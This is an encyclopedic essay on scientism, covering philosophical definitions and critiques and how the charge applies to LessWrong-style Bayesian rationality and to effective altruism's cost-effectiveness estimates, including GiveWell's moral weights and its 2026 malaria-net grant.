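# Scientism: the charge that rationalists and effective altruists overextend scientific method

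## What is scientism, and when is it a fair criticism?

Scientism means either excessive deference to science or the thesis that science is the only or best source of knowledge. People often confuse the two meanings, and they mostly use the word as a criticism. Writers who accuse someone of scientism usually mean that the person has used scientific methods, or the prestige of science, to address questions that call for something else, such as moral judgement, historical understanding or philosophical argument.

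Two overlapping movements often face this accusation. The rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and related blogs, tries to reason better, largely by using probability theory. (It is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes.) Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources.

Both movements use two ideas about reasoning under uncertainty. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is more likely than not but is far from sure. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 200 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 20 lives, so by that measure it is better than a project certain to save 15. Some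 people in these movements use the same arithmetic to think about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Many critics of these movements use the terms "economism", "positivism" or "false objectivity" to mean something close to scientism.

### From a neutral word to a reproach

The philosopher Susan Haack writes in *Six Signs of Scientism* (2012) that in the mid-nineteenth century "scientism" meant only "the habit and mode of expression of a man of science". "Science" had once covered any organised body of knowledge, including theology and law, but its meaning had just narrowed to physics, chemistry, biology and related fields. Haack dates the negative tone of "scientism" to the early twentieth century, but some religious writers used the word negatively before then. In 1876 Isaac Hecker complained in *The Catholic World* that "the votaries of scientism" were increasing, and a year later Canon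 Barry used the word against the biologist T. H. Huxley. The complaint itself is far older than the word. Gottlieb (2019), in *Recasting the “Scientism” Debate*, finds it in Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates is disappointed that Anaxagoras explains the world by air, aether and water without saying why things are arranged for the best.

In *Scientism and the Study of Society*, an essay published in three parts between 1942 and 1944, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that early students of the economy had let their problems guide their choice of methods, but that later social scientists had begun copying physics. He called this a "slavish imitation of the method and language of Science". He also called it "a very prejudiced approach" (quoted in Klein 2012, *Against Scientism*), because the imitator claims to know the right way to investigate a subject before having considered it. Eric Martin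 explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientism* article that Hayek thought knowledge of society draws on our inside acquaintance with human motives, which astronomers have no use for. Hayek did not object to disinterested inquiry itself.

James Ladyman (2018), in *Scientism with a Humane Face*, replies that the early critics turned out to be wrong. They objected to the scientific study of people and societies, but hardly anyone now believes that economists and psychologists know nothing. Ladyman argues that misapplying scientific methods is simply bad science and needs no special name. His reply works better against the word's early users in general than against Hayek, who never doubted that economists could know things and only disputed how they could know them.

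The philosopher Tom Sorell (1991), in *Scientism*, moved the complaint from method to value. He defines scientism as putting "too high a value on science" compared with other branches of learning or culture. Someone can overvalue science in this way without believing that it is the only source of knowledge, and the reverse is also possible. Wittgenstein wrote in the *Tractatus* that the totality of true propositions is the whole of natural science, yet he thought that practically everything important lay outside it, as Lugg and McDonald (1993) point out in their review of Sorell's book. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg holds that scientific methods are the only reliable way to know anything, but he calls it a "misty-eyed" delusion to treat science as the highest good. Sorell's charge therefore doesn't apply to Rosenberg, though it would apply to someone who grants that historians know a great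 deal but thinks their knowledge isn't worth paying for.

Lugg and McDonald sympathise with Sorell's conclusion but think his argument is missing a premise. Bacon, Descartes, Carnap and Quine all wanted philosophers to model their work on science, and calling that view scientism does not refute it. Sorell would have to show that they valued science *more than it deserves*, and Lugg and McDonald suspect him of moving from "highly" to "too highly" without an argument. Anyone who calls effective altruists scientistic because they like numbers likewise has to show that they value numbers too highly.

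### Haack's six signs

Haack means by scientism an "uncritically deferential attitude towards science". She concedes that on this definition it is trivially true that one should avoid it. All the work lies in saying when deference becomes excessive, and for that she offers six signs, each with examples:

1. Using "science" and "scientific" as general terms of praise. A historian who saw no evidence that the Greeks borrowed their philosophy from Egypt called the idea "unscientific", where "unsupported" would have done.
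2. Borrowing the manners and technical language of the sciences whether or not they are useful. David Abrahamson's "Second Law of Criminal Behavior" runs C = (T + S)/R: a criminal act equals a person's criminal tendencies plus the total situation, divided by the person's resistance.
3. A preoccupation with drawing a sharp line between science and pseudo-science. Karl Popper, who made openness to refutation the mark of a scientific theory, long excluded the theory of evolution as a "metaphysical research programme" and then changed his mind.
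4. A preoccupation with "the scientific method", supposed to explain why the sciences succeed. Philosophers have put forward induction, conjecture and refutation, and lately Bayesian reasoning (the updating of credences by the rules of probability), without agreeing on any. Haack prefers the physicist Percy Bridgman's account: "doing one's damnedest with one's mind, no holds barred".
5. Looking to the sciences for answers beyond their scope. A 2009 *Lancet* paper defended giving adolescents priority over infants for scarce medical resources, and cited as evidence surveys of which death most people think worse.
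6. Denying the worth of other kinds of inquiry, or of activities such as poetry and art. Haack's example is the assumption that statistical studies of law are inherently more valuable than traditional interpretive scholarship.

The disputes over rationalists, effective altruists and AI forecasters mainly concern sign 2 (borrowing the trappings of science), sign 5 (applying science to questions beyond its scope) and sign 6 (denying the legitimacy of other kinds of inquiry).

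The trappings in Abrahamson's formula are *borrowed* because nobody has a unit for criminal tendencies or a way to measure resistance, so the division adds nothing. "People offend when inclination and circumstance outweigh restraint" has the same content but looks less impressive. Haack does not object to real transfers of technique, such as historians using a cyclotron to compare the ink in early printed Bibles, or General Motors tracking defects in its cars with a model that epidemiologists had built for disease. She objects to borrowing "for display rather than serious use". She also worries that, even when the measurements are sound, tables and statistics can draw attention to the variables that researchers can measure and away from the ones that matter.

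Massimo Pigliucci, a biologist turned philosopher, gives a purer example of scientism in *The Problem with Scientism*, on the Blog of the APA. In 2005 Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people need positive and negative emotions in a ratio of exactly 2.9013 to 1 to flourish. The four decimal places should have aroused suspicion, since emotion is such a loosely defined quantity. Some years later Nicholas Brown, Alan Sokal and Harris Friedman published a scathing rebuttal, but when Pigliucci wrote in 2018, other researchers were still citing the original far more often than the rebuttal.

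Haack treats questions beyond the scope of science more carefully than many who borrow her list. An environmental scientist can predict what a dam will do to a river, but that prediction doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the losses. The *Lancet* paper went wrong because a survey can establish which policy most people believe is right, but not whether they are correct. Still, Haack does not think facts and values are wholly separate. What is good for people to do depends partly on what is good *for* people, and psychologists and economists can contribute to knowledge of that. So it is a mistake to treat scientific results as sufficient for an ethical conclusion, but not to treat them as relevant. Citing a randomised trial is therefore not, by itself, evidence of scientism in an effective altruist.

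Haack also accepts that people can prefer scientific work without denying the value of other inquiry. A university may reasonably favour medical research that could save many lives over less practical projects. She objects to the assumption that scientific inquiry is better *as such*, and compares asking whether science or literature matters more to asking whether a sense of humour or a sense of justice matters more.

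The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts Haack's definition but thinks her list describes only half of the problem. Her signs fit what he calls active scientism, which he associates with Richard Dawkins and whose adherents campaign to defend and extend the boundaries of science. Gelman worries more about passive scientism, whose adherents give no thought to those boundaries or to the foundations of scientific reasoning. His main example is Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. Its researchers studied questions about eating that science can address, and journals and news outlets passed on the results because the papers had random assignment, statistical significance and peer review. Only sign 2 resembles this problem, and only loosely. Random assignment is an excellent tool, unlike Abrahamson's equation, which never worked as one. The mistake was to trust any result from a study that used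 random assignment. Passive scientism may be the likelier failing for movements that take most of their evidence from published research.

### Strong scientism, weak scientism and self-refutation

As a thesis about knowledge, scientism has a strong and a weak version. Strong scientism is the claim that only scientific knowledge is knowledge, while weak scientism is the claim that scientific knowledge is the best we have, which leaves room for other kinds. These labels come from the philosopher Moti Mizrahi's *What's so bad about Scientism?* (2017). Amanda Bryant, in *The Supposed Spectre of Scientism*, calls Mizrahi's weak version "moderate" and uses "weak" for the milder claim that science is a comparatively excellent source of knowledge. She also distinguishes these claims about knowledge from claims about method (philosophers should work as scientists do) and about disciplines (science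 departments should absorb the others), and urges everyone to start by defining the term.

Everyday knowledge is a problem for the strong form of scientism. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent knows, without running a study, that a toddler likes to be tickled. Ladyman, who defends a kind of scientism, finds the strong claim implausible because we also know things by memory, perception and testimony. Some defenders define "science" broadly enough to include all this, but that brings the thesis closer to the claim that people learn about the world by looking and thinking sensibly, which almost nobody disputes.

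The best-known objection is that strong scientism refutes itself. In steps:

1. Suppose that only scientific findings are knowledge.
2. That supposition is not a scientific finding. No experiment establishes it. It is a philosophical claim about which beliefs deserve the name of knowledge.
3. So if the supposition is true, nobody knows that it is.

This does not prove strong scientism false, since a statement can be true even if no one can know it. But it is awkward for people who believe strong scientism, because they dismiss other people's philosophy for lacking scientific support, and their reason for doing so also lacks it.

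The third step fails if "best" replaces "only". Philosophical knowledge is still knowledge under weak scientism, so a person can know by philosophical argument that weak scientism is true. The thesis then awkwardly belongs to a class of knowledge that it ranks below science. Mizrahi tries to avoid this too by suggesting that one could get scientific evidence for the thesis by sampling claims from scientific and non-scientific disciplines, finding out which group does better, and generalising. To the objection that it is circular to vindicate science by scientific means, he answers that logicians can defend rules of deduction only by using deduction, so the objection would defeat all reasoning if it defeated his. That seems right as far as it goes. The harder problem is that somebody has to decide what makes one piece of knowledge better than another before the sampling starts, and no sample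 can settle that.

Ladyman instead follows Bas van Fraassen in treating scientism as a stance, a set of commitments and values about how to form beliefs, rather than a doctrine. Its central commitment is not to declare any subject off limits to science in advance. A commitment is not a claim to have discovered something, so it cannot fail its own test. But on van Fraassen's account there is no neutral way to decide between stances, so this defense gives a critic who does not share the stance no reason to adopt it.

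*Scientistic Philosophy, No; Scientific Philosophy, Yes* (Haack 2021) makes a related argument that does not depend on the word "only". Scientists assume that the world exists independently of our beliefs, that it contains kinds and laws, and that we can learn something about it through our senses and minds. Haack argues that the sciences can neither explain nor justify these assumptions, so anyone who rejects philosophy leaves scientific results without support. A believer in weak scientism can accept this because he doesn't reject philosophy, but he must admit that our best knowledge rests partly on knowledge he ranks lower.

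### What the defenders say

Mizrahi makes a good objection to defining scientism as *too much* respect for science, as Sorell and Haack do. That makes scientism an error by definition, much as defining abortion as murder makes abortion wrong by definition. Defenders could likewise define it as the *right* amount. Mizrahi therefore uses a neutral definition, under which a person can accept scientism without admitting to an error.

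His case that weak scientism is true is more mixed. He first argues from quantity. The arts and humanities produced between 1% and 3% of American research output from 1996 to 2014, and by one estimate 82% of humanities articles are never cited, against 27% in the natural sciences and 12% in medicine. These figures show that scientists publish more papers and cite one another more. Using them to measure knowledge substitutes what can be counted for what matters, which is the mistake Haack warned about.

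The argument from quality is stronger. Physicists can use the theory of relativity to explain planetary orbits, predict the bending of light and keep satellite navigation accurate. Mizrahi compares it with the philosophical thesis that there is an external world, which about 82% of philosophers accept, and finds nothing similar that anyone can do with that thesis. He answers the objection that philosophers and critics are not trying to explain things by counting articles in the JSTOR archive, where "explain" and related words appear at least as often in the humanities as in the sciences. But a judge interpreting a statute, or a person deciding whether a promise still binds, is not proposing a scientific theory, and successful prediction is a poor test of what they conclude. Even if weak scientism holds across the disciplines as a whole, a scientific method may not be the best one for a particular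 question, and people usually make the charge of scientism about particular questions.

The best-known popular defence is by the psychologist Steven Pinker. His 2013 essay for The New Republic, *Science Is Not Your Enemy*, called scientism "more of a boo-word than a label for any coherent doctrine" and proposed to reclaim the word for two ideals. The first is that the world is intelligible, so we should keep looking for deeper explanations and seldom settle for "it just is". The second is that knowledge is hard to get, because people are prone to illusion and error, so they need open debate, formal precision and empirical tests. Pinker rejects the idea that science should take over other fields, and writes that no sane thinker would explain the First World War in the language of physics.

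Pinker is close to Haack on ethics. He says scientific facts "do not by themselves dictate values", though they rule out some moral systems by discrediting the factual beliefs beneath them, such as a belief in vengeful gods. He adds that the facts, combined with "a few unexceptionable convictions" about welfare and living together, favour a morality of maximising the flourishing of humans and other sentient beings. A critic should challenge this last step, because people who value their own welfare and can negotiate with their neighbours have not yet agreed to maximise anyone's flourishing, let alone everyone's. Getting from one to the other takes moral philosophy. The biologist Austin Hughes made a different objection in *Scientism and the Integrity of the Humanities*, published in The New Atlantis. He replied that Pinker had defended science when his opponents were attacking scientism.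 This is partly fair, since much of Pinker's essay celebrates achievements that no serious critic denies, such as the end of smallpox.

Pinker is right, though, that people often use the word in place of an argument, and Haack agrees with him. She warns that "scientism" has become so pejorative that defenders of religious knowledge or of the autonomy of ethics sometimes think it enough to dismiss their critics as "scientistic" without engaging with what they said. The physicist Sean Carroll called for dropping the word in a 2013 blog post, *Let’s Stop Using the Word “Scientism”*. Pigliucci would keep it, noting that people also misuse "pseudoscience" and "scepticism" but nobody proposes dropping those words.

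Haack's advice about the word "pseudo-science", to say exactly what is wrong with the work, also applies to "scientism". The mathematics may add nothing to the argument, for example, or a speculation may be stated as confidently as an established result. If someone tells an effective altruist that the probability in her estimate is a guess, or that her measure of welfare leaves out something the recipients care about, she can check, then correct or defend the estimate.

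## Does LessWrong-style rationality claim too much for one method?

According to Asterisk's *rat traps*, Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. LessWrong's writers recommend many habits of thought, but they most often treat Bayes' rule, a formula for revising degrees of belief in response to evidence, as fundamental. Some critics think the community expects far too much of this formula, and others think it makes members too willing to overrule scientists.

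### What Bayes' rule settles

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. In this form the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the ratio is 20. Someone who began with a credence of 1% multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by 20 and gets 20 to 99, a credence of 20/119, or about 17%. Someone who began at 10% had odds of 1 to 9, now has 20 to 9, and should be about 69% sure.

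Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people have a disease, and a medical test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 4% of people without it. Then 80 people with the disease test positive, and so do 396 of the 9,900 without it. Only 80 of the 476 people who test positive have the disease, which is the same 17%.

Once people have the starting numbers, the rest is arithmetic. Someone who began at 1% has to take the evidence seriously, but even someone who began at 10% can't treat it as proof. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise their credences to about 80% and 98%, so people who start far apart can end up fairly close together.

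Philosophers often defend the rule with an argument about betting. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. He will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it doesn't. Together the bets cost him $1.20 and return exactly $1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* article explains, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used sure losses like this one, called Dutch books, to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. A later argument, credited to David Lewis, covers bets made at different times and supports updating by the rule. But these arguments only show that credences should be consistent, and a man who starts out 99% sure that the earth is hollow can still update exactly as the rule requires.

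Bayes' rule leaves three things to judgement. The first is the prior, the credence a person starts with. A doctor can get it from clinic records, but there are no such records for one-off claims, such as the claim that AI will cause human extinction. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 20 raises a credence of 1% to about 17%, while a ratio of 5 raises it to just under 5%. The third is which hypotheses to consider, since evidence that looks overwhelming in favour of a hypothesis over one rival may not favour it over another that nobody thought of.

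### Science or Bayes?

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that Bayesian reasoning can conflict with the rules of science, and he made it fairly clear that he favored Bayesian reasoning. His example came from quantum physics. Physicists describe a particle with a wavefunction, which can cover several possible results of a measurement, but an observer sees only one. On the traditional account, the wavefunction collapses to that result. On the many-worlds interpretation, it never collapses, and each possible result happens in its own branch of reality.

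Many-worlds does not seem to make any new prediction that physicists can test. Under the traditional rules of science, a new theory must make such a prediction to be accepted, so Yudkowsky concedes in *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?* that physicists who reject many-worlds are following the rules. He still thinks they are wrong, because collapse is an extra law that the evidence does not require, and a good Bayesian gives simpler theories higher priors.

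In the odds form of Bayes' rule, if both theories make the observed results equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The whole case for many-worlds therefore rests on the prior, which Bayes' rule does not supply. Yudkowsky gets his prior from Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that favours hypotheses that can be written as shorter computer programs. He says one could write out collapse and many-worlds as programs and "count the lines of code". But nobody can compute Solomonoff induction in general, the length of a program depends partly on the programming language, and it takes a philosophical argument to get from "shorter" to "more likely to be true". Simplicity may well favour many-worlds, but Yudkowsky's argument here is philosophy of physics and depends very little on Bayes' rule.

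He also chose quantum physics because it was unusually clear-cut. He grants that in healthcare or economics, people may not be able to say formally which hypothesis is simplest or what the evidence supports. This is a large concession, because most questions people want help with are more like healthcare than quantum physics.

Yudkowsky also makes a good case for the other side. In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* he describes science as a system designed for stubborn and self-deceiving people. Scientists can stay attached to their pet theories, but they can win only by making a prediction that might fail and having others replicate the result. Their stubbornness therefore drives them to run tests, and the group becomes more reliable than its members. Anyone who lets Bayesian reasoning override this system gives up that protection, which Yudkowsky calls "not a trivial step". In *The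 Dilemma* he asks whether it would help Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a famous theorem about Bayesian reasoners, to be told that he can do without experiments. Aumann is a believing Orthodox Jew who once helped to test the Torah for hidden prophecies.

The better charge against LessWrong-style rationality is excessive faith in a formal method, since it would be odd to accuse someone who thinks science is too slow and too timid of deferring to it uncritically. One of Haack's signs of scientism is close to this. It is a preoccupation with "the scientific method", and her examples include Bayesian reasoning. A person who believes that Bayes' rule is the hidden reason science works can be rude about scientists and still think that a single equation captures the essence of science.

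### Rebuilding philosophy on cognitive science

Luke Muehlhauser, one of LessWrong's most prolific early writers, gave critics stronger evidence in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011). He complained that philosophers rely on intuitions without knowing how brains produce them, spend too much time reinterpreting dead authors, and rarely learn any cognitive science or AI. He advised people who want to solve new problems, even ones that seem philosophical, to study mathematics and science instead, and to ask a well-read friend whether any of the philosophy is worth their time.

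Muehlhauser's low opinion of philosophy only partly fits Haack's sixth sign of scientism, denying the worth of other kinds of inquiry. He says that many important problems are philosophical and that philosophy is "unavoidable". He admires Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dennett, and notes that Judea Pearl's work on causality built on earlier work by philosophers. He also gives reasons for his low opinion, whereas Haack objects to people who simply assume that science is better. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy* (2013), he denies thinking that philosophy is useless without brain science, and cites the progress made by Hume and Frege.

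In the same reply, though, he says that almost all philosophy is useless for finding out what is true, and guesses that 99% of it is "crap", compared with 88% of physics. The figures are partly a joke (the web forum 4chan gets 99.99%), but he means the ranking seriously. His evidence for it is mostly his own impression from thousands of hours of reading. His position is weak scientism, combined with a very low opinion of philosophy.

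Muehlhauser's most specific argument is about definitions. Many philosophers have tried to define knowledge by a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, and others keep finding counterexamples. Muehlhauser replies that psychologists have shown that brains don't store concepts as such lists, so a philosopher could waste years looking for one. This is a good reason to doubt the project if she wants to describe the concept people already have, but a much weaker one if she wants a better concept. A reader pointed out that scientists themselves prefer tidier categories than everyday ones, which is why they don't class whales as fish.

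Starting from cognitive science is even harder in ethics. Another reader suggested that "ought" follows easily once a person specifies a goal, because scientists can find out what would achieve it. Someone replied that we condemn some people precisely for acting on their desires. Psychologists can discover what people want and how they might get it, but they can't determine from this which desires people should act on. But Muehlhauser doesn't dismiss all moral philosophy. In the same discussion, he called philosophers' work on moral uncertainty useful, meaning their work on how to act when unsure which ethical theory is right.

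A post on the Futurisms blog of The New Atlantis makes a broader complaint without using the word "scientism". The writer describes a "new rationalism" among researchers such as Daniel Kahneman, who study reasoning with the tools of psychology, statistics and economics. The writer says that LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which charged $3,900 for a workshop, go further by claiming to perfect reasoning. The post calls them "Vulcans", after Mr. Spock, and complains that they write as if nobody had thought about reason before them. It ends with the Marquis de Condorcet, who praised the progress of reason in a work he wrote while hiding from the French revolutionaries, and who died in prison a few months later.

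The point about history is fair, and Muehlhauser's impatience with dead authors is a good example. The writer's claim that rationalists show almost no worry about their own reasoning going wrong is weaker. Yudkowsky himself had used the French Revolution as a warning, writing that the Scientific Revolution lasted because its founders refused to trust even themselves. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and is probably the community's best-known author after Yudkowsky, answers this sort of criticism in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017). He points to his reviews of books about earlier rational reformers and how they failed, and admits that early LessWrong had many of the same faults. Knowing about these mistakes doesn't guarantee that the movement will avoid them.

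### Who chooses the hypotheses?

David Chapman, a former AI researcher at MIT, has a more damaging objection. He likes much of what LessWrong does, but argues in *Thinking about thinking* (2013) that Bayesian methods solve a small and easy part of the problem. Before using them, a person has to specify the hypotheses, what counts as evidence, how to recognise it and, for a decision, the available actions. Bayesians take all this as given, and what remains, Chapman says, is "just arithmetic".

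Suppose researchers want to find the cause of manic depression. They can't consider every hypothesis, since any grain of sand in the universe could be proposed as the cause. Everyone ignores these hypotheses without calculating anything, because they already know roughly what an answer would look like. The researchers also need the right vocabulary. "Sadness" is probably too broad, because it covers things that may have different causes, while a list of the voltages of individual neurons would contain billions of irrelevant details. Whether a description is useful depends on the task, and researchers usually find a good one by going back and forth between describing the problem and trying to solve it.

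Chapman takes an example from his own work that involves no probabilities. A robot that can move only one block at a time has to stack a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one. If it starts by putting red on green, it is stuck, because it can't move the green block with the red one on top. Dozens of researchers had written complicated programs for such planning problems, but the programs sometimes failed. After a year of false starts, Chapman recast the problem in mathematical logic, which led him to a simple method and a proof that it always works. He was very uncertain during that year, but he doesn't think putting numbers on his doubts would have helped.

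Later he and Phil Agre decided that researchers had been working on the wrong problem. People making scrambled eggs look in the pan to see what to do next, rather than planning every movement in advance. He and Agre wrote programs that handled uncertain situations the same way, by checking for the information they needed, and the code used no probabilities.

A Bayesian could reply that the mind does something like Bayesian updating unconsciously. Chapman compares this reply to crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. The Bayesian could also say that an ideal reasoner would consider every hypothesis, as in Solomonoff induction. That may be true, but no actual person can do it, so it doesn't help anyone decide which hypotheses to consider.

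Chapman also makes a more disputed technical argument. The physicist E. T. Jaynes claimed that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for inference of any kind. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, Chapman answers that probability theory extends only the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". It has no way of its own to express relations between different things, such as "every vertebrate has a father", and mathematicians have not yet found a general way to combine it with the richer logic that can. A 2016 reply, *Probability Does Extend Logic*, dismisses most of this as a complaint about notation and the ambiguity of English. Chapman's argument about framing does not depend on who is right, because people would still have to think of the hypotheses even if probability theory could express all of them.

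How far this counts against LessWrong depends on what its members claim. Chapman says only that they "sometimes" treat probability as the main tool of clear thinking. Alexander lists probability as one of many things he thinks the art of rationality involves, along with noticing biases, avoiding arguments about words, reading studies properly and finding out which experts are credible. Chapman could accept most of that list.

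### The opposite complaint

In 2015 the blogger Chris (Topher) Hallquist accused the community of being "against scientific rationality" and of having "crackpot tendencies". His best argument concerns Yudkowsky's contrast between science and Bayes. People are not ideal reasoners, and Hallquist wrote that dropping the rules of science because an ideal reasoner might not need them is like abolishing the police because we wouldn't need them if Superman existed. Science may be slow because the questions are hard, and its social rules may be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on them.

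Alexander quotes the complaint at length in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* and defends Yudkowsky on most of the details. Hallquist had said Yudkowsky was sure that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, but Yudkowsky had given only the core technology an 80 to 90% chance of working and had declined to estimate the chance that humanity would last long enough to use it. Hallquist had also said Yudkowsky never sent readers to other views of quantum physics, but Yudkowsky had told them to check a textbook and ask a physicist they trusted.

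The defence is weaker on diet. Yudkowsky had written that dietary scientists killed millions by ignoring their own evidence, citing the journalist Gary Taubes. Alexander thinks Taubes was wrong about half the time, but he defends the death toll. He says that if obesity kills 370,000 people a year, and bad official advice made the problem even 10% worse for thirty years, "millions" is no exaggeration. That comes to about 1.1 million deaths, and the 10% is a supposition. Alexander also concedes that Yudkowsky is often overconfident.

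Alexander's main reply is that rationalists oppose science only in the sense that they want something stricter, and he compares them to a Soviet citizen who opposes Stalin by demanding fifty Stalins. He cites a well-conducted meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, which found evidence for psychic powers with odds against chance of billions to one. Hardly any scientists believe it, and Bayes' rule helps to explain why they are right. The evidence overwhelmingly favours psychic powers over pure luck. But subtly flawed experiments would produce the same results, and everyone already knows that experiments are often flawed, so the studies barely favour psychic powers over that explanation. People who reject the meta-analysis are using their priors to overrule a result obtained by following the rules, and Alexander says everyone does this already.

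Alexander adds that a doctor often cannot wait for science to finish. He once asked two of the top psychiatrists in his state the same question and got opposite answers, and each man was certain that the research supported him. This shows that people sometimes need judgement that experts cannot supply, but not that studying LessWrong improves that judgement. Hallquist, borrowing a point from the economist Robin Hanson, had argued that finding faults in the experts gets people only so far unless they have a way to do better. Alexander replied that clear thinking is probably a learnable skill and that nobody had yet written good evidence-based textbooks for it. Three years later, in *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), he reported a widespread feeling among rationalists that they had made the least progress in the art of rationality.

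### Reading the studies

Another blogger, at Almost Diamonds, rejected rationalism because she was an empiricist, and said that rationalists "think but they don't study". Alexander's answer, *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*, begins by distinguishing the community's rationalism from Descartes's. Yudkowsky had listed empiricism, scholarship and humility among his twelve virtues of rationality. Alexander also points to members' research. Muehlhauser's post about productivity has 57 citations to journal articles, and Alexander's own literature reviews, on subjects such as antidepressants and marijuana legalisation, cover fifty or sixty studies each.

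Alexander then argues that reading studies is not enough. Someone who has read five papers on racism in the courts will not change her mind just because an opponent has read ten. Creationists and homeopaths publish hundreds of papers a year. She will want to know whether the methods were sound and whether he picked only the papers that suited him. This checking is nearly the opposite of what Gelman calls passive scientism, the trust in any result that comes with random assignment and a significant p-value. But Alexander goes too far when he says he would trust a rational person who knows one study far more than an irrational person who knows fifty. Even a clever reader who knows only one study cannot tell whether the other forty-nine contradict it.

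Both complaints can be true of the same person, because overrating a method can lead someone to underrate experts. The clearest case is Yudkowsky's argument for many-worlds, in which too much confidence in a formal measure of simplicity made him willing to overrule the physicists who disagreed. (Some experts, including the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, agree with his conclusion, which is a reason to take many-worlds seriously but doesn't settle the question.) The complaints don't apply equally to everyone, though. Muehlhauser trusts cognitive scientists but underrates philosophers. Neither complaint fits someone who reads fifty studies of antidepressants, checks their methods and says how sure she is of the result.

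## Can effective altruism's measurements settle how to do good?

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism (EA), calls it a project "in the same way that science is an intellectual and practical project" (*definition of ea*, reposted in 2018). He means that its members aren't committed to any particular claim about what helps people, so they can drop a charity as scientists drop a theory. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), he distinguishes science, which discovers general truths, from engineering, which uses them to build things that benefit society.

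Choosing a charity is like engineering. An engineer can work out which bridge would carry the most traffic, but someone has to decide that traffic is what matters. MacAskill makes a decision of this kind when he defines effective altruism as aiming to maximise wellbeing, counting everyone's equally, and no experiment could show that this is the right aim.

### Putting different outcomes on one scale

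GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes its calculations in detail. Its researchers use trials and surveys to estimate what a programme achieves, and from that its cost per death averted or per child treated. They can't decide from these costs alone whether to prefer averting deaths to treating children. For that they use "moral weights", which express the value of every outcome in the same units. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

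GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) gives very rough estimates of what $10,000 could do in three different programmes. They can be combined with the weights that GiveWell (2025) lists:

| What $10,000 might do | Weight for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| Double the consumption of 15 people for a year | 1 | 15 |
| Correct clubfoot for 8 children | 30 | 240 |
| Prevent 2 children aged one to four from dying of malaria | 127 | 254 |

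The malaria programme barely beats clubfoot treatment, and would lose to it if a child's life were worth less than 120 units. Cash is far behind, and would win only if saving a child were worth less than doubling the consumption of eight people for a year. These figures leave out some of the benefits of cash, and GiveWell now thinks one large cash programme is three to four times as cost-effective as it used to believe, but quadrupling cash's figure of 15 gives only 60. So the measurements come close to settling the choice between cash and malaria prevention, at least for people willing to make such comparisons, but they don't settle the choice between malaria prevention and clubfoot treatment.

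The weights have changed a lot. In early 2019 they came mainly from GiveWell's staff, who put a child's life at 48 units and an adult's at 85. The research organisation IDinsight then surveyed about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who cared more than the staff did about preventing deaths, especially children's. GiveWell raised both weights to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and it now uses 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

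The weight for a child therefore more than doubled without any new discovery about malaria. Surveys can show what people value but not whether those values are right. Haack made this complaint about the *Lancet* paper on scarce medical resources. GiveWell doesn't claim otherwise, and calls the weights "ultimately subjective" and its way of setting them unsatisfactory.

### A $276 million estimate

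In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will pay for 92 million nets and avert 67,000 deaths, which works out at about $4,100 per death averted. GiveWell considers the grant 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, giving cash to very poor people. Its minimum for funding a programme is 6 times that benchmark.

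The best-measured input is the effect of the nets. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, GiveWell estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the location. It bases this estimate mainly on a meta-analysis of 23 randomised trials.

Other inputs are factual but need more judgement. Three sources put the share of Congolese children who die before the age of five at 6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%, and GiveWell gives them equal weight to get 8.4%. It estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of those deaths, but says this could be off by 30% in either direction. It also has to guess what would happen without the grant. It thinks 16 of the country's 26 provinces would get no mass distribution of nets, and it worries that other funders may cut their spending in response to such a large gift.

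If all 67,000 deaths were of children aged one to four, averting them would be worth about 8.5 million units under the moral weights. That is roughly ten times the benchmark per dollar, and other benefits, such as less illness, bring the total to 16 times. With the old staff weight of 48, the value of averting the deaths would fall from ten times the benchmark to about four.

GiveWell also checked whether earlier net campaigns in the country had worked. It compared children born in the year after a campaign with children born just before it, and found 16% lower mortality among those born after. The confidence interval for that first-year estimate included zero, according to GiveWell's footnotes to the announcement, but the results for all the groups born after a campaign were statistically significant when taken together. GiveWell then hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.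 By checking the evidence this way, GiveWell avoided what Gelman calls passive scientism, which is trusting any study that has the right trappings.

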